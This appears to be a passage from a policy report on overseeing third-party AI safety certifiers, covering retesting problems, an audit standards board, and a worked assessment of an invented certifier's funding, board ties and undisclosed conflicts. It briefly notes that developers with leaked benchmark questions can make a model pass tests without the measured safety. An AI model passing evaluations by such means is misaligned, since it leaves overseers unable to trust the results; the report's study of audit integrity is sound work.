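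These calculations hold only if the selection is random. A developer that can refuse a retest will do so where it has something to hide, and a certifier that learns the selection early can repair those files and leave the others alone, as KPMG tried to do.

### Why AI is harder to retest

In the Gujarat experiment, staff could return to the same chimney to repeat the pollution readings, but an AI model may have changed or been replaced before anyone retests it. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, point out that in less than a year ChatGPT moved from one underlying model to another and then gained the ability to handle images. If a retester finds a dangerous ability in the new version, the certifier can truthfully say that it tested the old one.

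The software around a model can also change. Manheim and colleagues recall that people first assumed models producing only text could not carry out long projects. Then in 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a model together to pursue a plan. If a certifier had correctly found no such ability in early 2023, that finding could have been out of date within months, even if the model had not changed.

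The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". But for systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Certificates last up to four years for the high-risk uses the Act lists and up to five for AI in products, which is a long time in this field.

Two honest tests can also give different results by chance. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 8% of runs. A retester who runs the test 20 times has a 19% chance of never seeing it (0.92²⁰). The regulator should therefore decide in advance how many runs a retest needs and how large a difference counts as an error, because otherwise either side could attribute a disagreement to chance.

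Repeating the same questions is also a problem because the developer may have learned them by then. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had access to many of the questions and answers without the public knowing. A model can then do well on the test without having the ability or safety the test was meant to measure. New questions avoid this problem but make the original and repeat results harder to compare.

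Access is the most serious obstacle to repeat testing. The retester needs the same version of the model and the same permissions as the certifier, and the developer controls both. The developer may have good reasons to limit how many outsiders handle its most valuable secret, but it can also use those reasons to avoid a second opinion.

A contract or a law can ease most of these problems if it applies before the first test. The developer would keep a frozen copy of each certified version for, say, a year, and give access to a retester whom the regulator chooses. The certifier would keep every question, setting and answer. The retester could then check the records first, which takes little work and reveals no more of the model, and rerun only the tests whose results look doubtful. If the developer deletes the certified version early, the regulator could treat the certificate as expired.

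### A board to oversee AI auditors

Somebody would have to choose the sample, set the rules for disagreement and remove certifiers who keep getting it wrong. Deborah Raji's plan for a national oversight board would give these jobs to one body. Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board. They argue mainly that written standards go out of date within a year or so, while a permanent board can keep revising them. They want the board to examine how developers build models and how seriously staff take safety, as well as the finished product. They compare it with the bodies that oversee aviation, nuclear power, medicines and accounting.

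Their comparison covers bodies with very different powers. Lamoreaux's evidence concerns the PCAOB, which inspects auditors' files. A board that only writes standards is more like the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which has no role in inspecting them. Better standards alone would not have sent anyone to look at PIP's accounts, so a board without inspectors would leave out inspection, the part with the best evidence behind it.

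Elected governments should set the pass mark for a safety test, rather than such a board. How much risk of a cyberattack to accept in return for a more useful model is not a technical question, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group argues that standards bodies should not decide it. That argument has much less force against a board that decides how many times to run a test, who may run it and which ties disqualify them.

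Industry could also capture the board, and Manheim and colleagues accept that this has happened in other regulated industries. The PCAOB's structure offers some protection through a compulsory fee, members appointed by a public authority, and a limit on how many members come from the accounting profession. The prospect of future jobs in the industry would remain a danger, as the KPMG case showed.

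The number of staff the board needs depends on what it does. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave security and governance audits to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that this might take hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US. A board that inspected certifiers and arranged retests would need far fewer people, because only a handful of certifiers can yet test frontier models. It would be easier to set up now, while a small team could examine every certifier each year, than after dozens of firms had built their businesses on unchecked certificates.

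## A worked assessment of a certifier

Larkfield is an invented certifier with invented finances, directors and contracts, but the laws in this example are real. It is a US non-profit that tests frontier models and issues safety certificates. In early 2028 it applies to California's Government Operations Agency to become an independent verification organization (IVO) under SB 813, and it attaches a self-audit in which it concludes that it is independent. The agency has not yet written its detailed criteria, so this assessment uses the wording of the statute instead.

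### Where the money comes from

Larkfield has an income of $12 million a year. The foundation that supports it holds 40% of its wealth in AI shares.

| Source | Amount | Share of income | Share tied to AI companies | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developer A | $3.6 million | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Fees from developer B | $1.8 million | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| Fees from developer C | $1.2 million | 10% | 100% | 10% |
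| Foundation | $4.2 million | 35% | 40% | 14% |
| State contract | $1.2 million | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | $12 million | 100% | | 69% |

Direct income from the industry is 55%. The foundation's indirect exposure (its share of Larkfield's income multiplied by the share of its wealth in AI) adds 14%:

> 55% + (35% × 40%) = 69%

The 69% is easy to misread because it adds a rough weight for the foundation's financial motive (14%) to the share of Larkfield's income that AI companies supply (55%). The 14% understates the foundation's power. The foundation supplies 35% of the income, more than any other payer, including developer A, and could withdraw all of it if it took offence. Altogether, 90% of the income comes from payers with some stake in AI companies.

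The total also doesn't show how exposure differs between clients. Suppose half of the foundation's AI shares are in developer A. Larkfield's exposure to A is then 37% (30% plus 35% × 20%), while its exposure to C may be only 10%. If closure is the worst penalty Larkfield faces, and income is a fair guide to each client's value, Larkfield would profit on average from a false pass for A unless the chance of discovery was above 30%. The threshold is 15% for B and 10% for C. Larkfield could therefore be strict with C and still be under pressure to be lenient with A.

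### Who holds the votes

Larkfield's nine directors set its standards and appoint its chief executive. Staff issue certificates, but only the board can withdraw one. Every board decision requires five votes, however many directors attend.

| Number of directors | Tie to the AI industry | Counted in the self-audit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works for developer B | Yes |
| 1 | Works for an AI company that is not a client | Yes |
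| 2 | Left developer A and still hold its shares | No |
| 1 | Foundation's nominee, whom it can replace at any time | No |
| 4 | None found | No |

Larkfield's self-audit reports two industry members, or 22% of the board, too few to pass or block a decision on their own. A full check of past employers, shareholdings and nomination rights finds five directors with industry ties, or 56%, which is exactly enough to carry a vote.

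Larkfield could fairly dispute the fifth tie, that of the foundation's nominee. The foundation has 60% of its wealth outside AI and may support Larkfield because it worries about the technology. Without the nominee the count is four, one short of a majority, so the most serious finding about the board depends on its most debatable tie. The foundation's right to replace the nominee at any time is a good reason to count the nominee, though the case would be weaker if the nominee had a fixed term.

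The five also have different interests. If the board considered withdrawing A's certificate, the two shareholders could lose money, while the director from B might be glad to see a rival in trouble. But all five might well agree to make the tests easier for everyone.

Recusal would not solve the problem under the present rules. If all five withdrew from the decision about A, the other four could not cast five votes, so A would keep its certificate whatever the evidence. If only the two shareholders and B's employee withdrew, two of the remaining six could still prevent A from losing its certificate.

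### The self-audit, line by line

Larkfield arranged its self-audit under the four topics in the 2025 version of SB 813: the board, resources, funding and civil society. California later dropped the clause listing them. A similar Virginia bill (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) would have required certifiers to report their funding and audit the composition of their own boards. But *SB 384* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), as passed, only orders a study of whether such a framework is feasible. Larkfield's self-audit is therefore voluntary, and Larkfield chose the definitions.

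| Line in the self-audit | What Larkfield left out | Document that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| "Two of our nine directors come from the AI industry." | Two directors' shares in A; the foundation's nominee | Directors' declarations and share records; the foundation's grant agreement |
| "We have the resources to carry out our plan." | A can end its contract, and Larkfield's access to its models, at 60 days' notice | The contract with A |
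| "Our funding is diverse: 55% fees, 35% philanthropy and 10% public money." | Three developers pay all the fees; the foundation owns AI shares | Larkfield's client accounts; the foundation's list of investments |
| "Civil society is represented on our advisory council." | The council has no vote | The bylaws |
| "We found no material conflicts." | Who looked, in which records, and what counted as material | The working papers behind the self-audit |

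The 2025 wording would have allowed the first four omissions, because it named topics without setting questions. Every figure Larkfield gives is correct, but the facts don't support the conclusion in the last line. Larkfield may still have reached it honestly, since perhaps nobody asked the two former employees whether they had kept their shares.

The 2026 law gives Larkfield less discretion, at least in principle. Applicants have to show how they identify conflicts of interest, so the agency could treat the missing shareholdings as a gap in the application. If Larkfield's managers knew about the shareholdings, the claim of "no material conflicts" might also be a material misrepresentation, for which Larkfield could later lose its designation.

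The signed text of SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy, requires an IVO's annual report to include any changes to its application information. If the application form requires Larkfield to list every director's shares in AI companies, it will have to report later purchases. Otherwise, a director could buy shares in A the day after designation, and the annual report might not include them.

California's other law, AB 1405, would not fill this gap. Once registered, Larkfield will have to correct its published details within 90 days of a material change, but those details don't include directors or donors. It also isn't clear that a director's personal shares would count as the auditor's own interest under the law's general rule on independence.

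One omission fits none of the four topics: Larkfield's contract lets A veto publication of its reports. Real contracts have included such terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR's reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. But Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact in METR's November assessment of its research.

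METR told readers about the terms both times. A veto over publication is harder to detect when a developer uses it, because no report is published that could disclose it. Larkfield's 69% and 56% would be the same with or without the veto. SB 813 may also allow the veto, since it requires that the assessed party not control the conclusions or recommendations but doesn't expressly mention publishing them.

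### Should the regulator designate it?

The agency should not designate Larkfield on this application. Larkfield's fees are probably acceptable under SB 813, but it missed or left out three of its five tied directors, so it has not shown that it can identify its conflicts, let alone manage them.

The agency can ask for the missing documents and invite Larkfield to reapply once the two directors have sold their shares, the foundation can no longer replace its nominee at will, and A has given up its veto. It should also ask for a recusal rule that leaves enough votes to reach a decision.

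The main argument for leniency is that there are few certifiers, and California might end up with none. But Larkfield would keep all its technical staff under these changes, and a delay of some months would not stop anyone from releasing a model, because SB 813 doesn't require any company to use an IVO. Larkfield might reasonably reply that it broke no published limit, so the agency would have a stronger case if it put limits in its criteria beforehand. The agency will have to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers may know a lot about testing, but they also have an interest in how strict the limits are.

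### Should a customer rely on the certificate?

Suppose a hospital is considering A's model for drafting replies to patients, and A shows it a certificate from Larkfield. The hospital can't inspect Larkfield's board or demand to see its contracts. It has no legal right to the full report behind the certificate either, but it can ask A for the report and refuse to buy the model without it.

Once it has the report, the hospital could treat the certificate as a reason to test the model on its own material, with its own doctors marking the replies. It should not rely on the certificate for anything it can't test, such as whether A protects the model from theft. The same certificate for a model from C would deserve somewhat more trust, because Larkfield depends less on C and no director is known to own shares in C.

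The hospital also shouldn't give an official listing too much weight, because the text of AB 1405 on CalMatters requires the state's registry to disclose prominently that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement of the auditor.

### Should a developer hire it?

Illinois's audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to DLA Piper (2026), so large frontier developers will have to choose an auditor. Cooley (2026) describes the law as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to making them show that their safety processes work as intended.

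If Developer A wants anyone outside the company to believe the result, it should use another certifier until Larkfield changes its board. Larkfield would do poorly on Anthropic's criteria for evaluators, which cover equity and dependence. Larkfield owns no shares in A, but two of its directors do, and losing 30% of its income would probably force it to dismiss staff.

A fourth developer, D, has no ties to Larkfield yet. Its main worry is confidentiality, because one Larkfield director works for B and another for a different AI company. D could hire Larkfield if the contract kept directors away from D's files and test results, and required those two directors to recuse themselves from any decision about D. D should also insist that Larkfield may publish without D's consent. D may find that term uncomfortable, but readers will trust a favourable report more if they know that D could not have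 stopped an unfavourable one.

A developer that only wanted a pass would find Larkfield's dependence on its clients attractive, which is one reason not to leave the choice of certifier entirely to developers.

### Changing one feature at a time

**Central payment.** Suppose California made developers pay into a fund that assigned certifiers to them and paid the fees. Larkfield would still get $6.6 million from developers, so the 55% would not change. But A could no longer punish a harsh report by moving its 30% to another certifier, and if the fund wrote the contracts, it could remove A's veto. The fund would become Larkfield's largest payer, so it would matter who appoints the fund's managers. The board would still have five tied directors.

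**Removing the tied shareholdings.** If the two former employees sold their shares in A, the number of tied directors would fall from five to three (33%). Those three could not pass a motion on their own, and could block one only if at least two of the other six were absent. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so the two could leave the board instead if they found no buyer. Their friendships at A would remain, as would Larkfield's dependence on A's fees.

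The foundation could sell its AI shares too. This would remove the 14% indirect exposure and most of the reason to count its nominee as tied to the industry, but the foundation could still withdraw 35% of Larkfield's income.

**Outside sampling.** An outsider who compared the self-audit with the underlying records would probably find the missing ties. With only nine directors, there is little reason to sample. A random check of two would miss all three unreported ties 42% of the time (6/9 × 5/8), and checking all nine would take little longer.

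The outsider could also repeat some of Larkfield's tests. If the regulator retests one certificate in six, a false pass has a 17% chance of being selected. If retests always find the fault, that exceeds the chance of discovery needed to make a false pass unprofitable for B (15%) and C (10%), but is well below the 30% needed for A. If retests find only 70% of faults, the chance of discovery drops to 12%, which is enough only for C. Retesting every certificate that Larkfield gives A would raise the chance of discovery for A to 70%. The regulator would therefore get more from its budget by concentrating on A, Larkfield's largest client, than by sampling all three equally.

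| Concern | Compulsory central payment | Two directors sell their shares in A | Outside sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A can withdraw 30% of income | Removed | Remains | Remains, but a false pass becomes riskier |
| The foundation can withdraw 35% of income | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Tied directors can carry a vote | Remains | Removed | Remains, but readers know about it |
| Larkfield hasn't reported some ties | Remains | Remains for the foundation's nominee | Mostly removed |
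| A can veto publication | Removed if the fund writes the contract | Remains | Remains, but an outsider who sees the contract can disclose it |

### Why there is no overall score

Larkfield's 69% for income and 56% for the board measure different things, and there is no evidence on how many points of income should equal one seat on a board. A regulator therefore has no good basis for averaging them into a score of about 62, even though a single score would make certifiers easy to rank and customers with little time might welcome it.

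An average also doesn't account for thresholds. Each tied director who leaves lowers the score by the same amount, between five and six points, but the drop from five to four matters much more than the drop from four to three because it ends the tied directors' power to carry a vote by themselves. A certifier with no AI money and five tied directors would score 28, less than half of Larkfield's score, although tied directors would have the same majority on its board.

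The foundation would count twice, once for its money and again for its nominee. A's veto would not count, because it isn't a percentage. Central payment would leave the score unchanged even though it removed A's hold over Larkfield's fees.

Even two measures of income can move in opposite directions. If D became a client and paid $3 million a year, A's share of Larkfield's income would fall from 30% to 24%, while the share from all developers would rise from 55% to 64%. This would be an improvement for someone assessing a certificate for A's model, but a worse result for someone deciding whether Larkfield should write standards for the whole industry.

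A regulator could set a separate limit for each concern instead. It might cap income from any one client at 20%, keep the number of tied directors below what is needed to carry or block a vote, and forbid vetoes over publication. The 20% figure would be a matter of judgment. Larkfield would fail all three tests, and finding a fourth client would not make up for A's veto.
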